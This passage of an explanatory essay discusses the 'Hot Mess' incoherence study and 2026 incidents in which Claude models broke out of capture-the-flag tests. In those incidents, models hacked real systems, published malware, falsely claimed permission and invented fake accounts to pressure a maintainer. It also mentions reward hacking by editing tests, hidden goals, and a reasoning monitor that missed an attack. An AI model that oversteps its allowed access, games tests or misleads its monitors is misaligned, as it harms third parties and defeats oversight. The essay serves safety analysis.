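The researchers make an important exception for goals that developers reward by mistake. Suppose a company rewards a programming model for passing tests, and the model learns that it can pass them by changing the tests. A more capable model would do this more reliably, so its errors would become more consistent as it improved. The study's tasks had clearly correct answers and contained little of this problem, but real training may contain more. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Fortune (2026) that recent leading models cheat, lie and scheme to reach a goal far more often than earlier ones, and often break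 their users' rules.

### Does inconsistency make a system safer?

The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* criticises the researchers for switching between their technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary one. In the ordinary sense, an incoherent person rambles and gets little done. By the technical definition, System C is completely incoherent even though it would make an excellent forecaster, and a broken program that answers 13 to every question is perfectly coherent. The post also objects that the paper's abstract emphasised the cases where incoherence rose with model size, when in most of the experiments it stayed the same or fell.

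The researchers accepted part of this. One of them agreed that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. They revised their blog post, and the revised *The Hot Mess of AI* has "error-incoherence" where an earlier abstract had "incoherence". But they stood by their main findings, replying that the effect of size is mixed, that the effect of length is very robust, and that measured trends are a better guide to superintelligent systems than thought experiments.

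On the programming problems, errors and error incoherence both rose with the number of actions. The rise in incoherence doesn't follow simply from models making more mistakes on harder tasks, which is why some readers thought the effect of length was trivial. If every pass-or-fail test became harder to the same degree, so that the pass rate fell from 90 to 60 per cent, incoherence would fall from 0.9 to 0.6. A larger share of the failures must therefore have come from tests that the model sometimes passed, and a smaller share from tests that it never passed.

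Difficulty may explain the result in another way. Some questions have only one plausible short argument but several plausible long ones that lead to different answers. Long attempts at such a question would give more varied answers even if the model reasoned just as well. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out, because the question itself causes the variation. We would then learn less from the finding about how models think, but it might still hold for long real-world jobs, which usually have many plausible ways to go wrong.

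Hägele and colleagues also make a less convincing theoretical argument that only a vanishingly small share of possible systems consistently pursue one goal, so we shouldn't expect AI to do so without considerable effort. The critical post replies that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English, and language models do that very well because companies train them to. Companies are also putting enormous effort into AI that can pursue a goal through weeks of difficult work.

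The most important objection for safety is that the study measures consistency across attempts, not within a single attempt. A burglar who picks a house at random each night is unpredictable, but may still plan each burglary well and succeed. Similarly, a machine that adopted a different bad goal in every run could pursue each one competently.

The researchers answer that this would still be safer than a goal that is stable over time and shared by every copy of the machine. That seems right for a takeover that needs thousands of copies to cooperate, but it is less reassuring when a single run can do great damage. If one run in 100,000 went badly wrong and a company started a million runs a day, about ten would go badly wrong each day, whether or not they shared a purpose.

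The study could also miss a machine that hid its goal, because the machine would give the right answers during testing and add nothing to the measured error. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which needs a known correct result, can reveal little about hidden objectives.

### The security tests of 2026

Several failures in 2026 provide a more realistic test of the theory. They include four break-ins that followed when a configuration mistake connected Claude models to the internet. All the failures happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve hidden data from a practice computer network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that several of its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic identified the fourth incident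 later, and a search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

In July Anthropic thought the models had attacked real organisations because they believed these were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now blamed biased reasoning, which led the models to discount evidence that their surroundings were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

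Anthropic was most worried about Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and all of them probably belonged to security companies that were checking new software. The model used what it obtained to enter one company's live database. It repeatedly wrote that everything around it was simulated. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion only about 1 per cent of the time.

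Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with changes. At one decision point, when there were stronger signs that the target was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that it might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model went ahead about as often as before. An explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, although in 22 per cent of replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

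Reminders worked best when they were recent. When a message about the limits of the task came immediately before the next action, the model stopped 90 per cent of the time. It stopped 55 per cent of the time if it had taken one more turn since the message, and 40 per cent if it had taken three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied closely.

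The other models went wrong in different ways:

- **An internal research model** lost its target when the test environment shut it down automatically. It investigated at length whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was in a complete replica, and broke into neighbouring systems. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but did so in only 5.5 per cent of replays from that point.
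- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name was almost the same as that of the fictional target. Four separate runs made this mistake. Asked whether it had permission, the model said yes 75 per cent of the time. Asked who had given it, it always conceded that it had none.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times, and also broke into somebody else's machine.

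Anthropic found no sign in any of these cases that a model had a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what it was doing.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own in July. AISI's *Incident Report* says it tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and without some of the usual safety filters. Its technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, counted 19 cases of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts at two exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 was responsible for such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

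In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no real harm. According to Cyber Daily, AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and AISI thought this had pushed the models towards more transgressive solutions.

AISI (2026) replayed the situation in a simulation and found that telling the model its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. The problem was particularly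 pronounced in Mythos 5, but other companies' models produced similar results.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a flat statement stopped the original plan. But the scenarios were different, and Anthropic put its statement immediately before the model's next action, where its reminders also worked best. Replays have the further weakness that a model is correct when it says it is in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad conduct in such tests as important evidence, because the original incident showed that a model may also say it is in a simulation when the people are real.

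### Incompetence or misplaced persistence?

Error incoherence is misleading here. If the correct result is to stay within the limits of the test, Mythos 5 passed in 34 of AISI's 43 runs, or 79 per cent. Its error incoherence was therefore 0.79, which would count as mostly a hot mess. Its behaviour did vary from run to run, but in at least the worst of them it acted with a clear purpose, inventing people to put pressure on a stranger. If the four runs of Opus 4.7 were the only ones of that test, its error incoherence was 0, although its fault was much the same.

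The early version of Opus 4.6 comes closest to plain blundering. It broke its own target and would have stopped if the test had been better designed to allow it. The internal research model misread the evidence, but it might also have stopped if it could. When Anthropic replayed the research model's incident with a way to end the task without penalty, the model ended it every time, within four turns of finding its target gone.

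Incompetence explains Mythos 5 much less well. When it saw the evidence piece by piece, Mythos 5 could mostly tell a real system from a simulated one. Opus 4.7 could likewise work out that it had no permission as soon as somebody asked the right question. Both models had the knowledge they needed and carried on without using it. That is a failure of judgement, but one that consistently favours finishing the task.

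Highly capable systems fail in both ways, in proportions that differ between incidents. The models were mistaken about where they were or what they were allowed to do, and because they persisted, their mistakes became attacks. They were pursuing the goal that people had given them, which distinguishes them from the paperclip machine, but like it they gave too little weight to everyone else.

Anthropic couldn't identify a definite cause of the biased reasoning, though training that rewards models for completing tasks is an obvious candidate. Biased reasoning did not become more common during the training runs Anthropic examined, and adding more training aimed at good conduct reduced it.

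The distinction affects which protections are likely to work. A fresh copy of a model, given the evidence but not the history of the task, might catch a misreading that the original reasoned its way into. This would help less with a model that acknowledges that an attack would hurt someone and carries it out anyway. Blocking the model's access would work in either case. Reading its reasoning may not, because Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude, as the model had, that the environment was simulated.

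In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were right, so the test doesn't show whether they would have stopped if they had mistaken a real environment for a simulated one.
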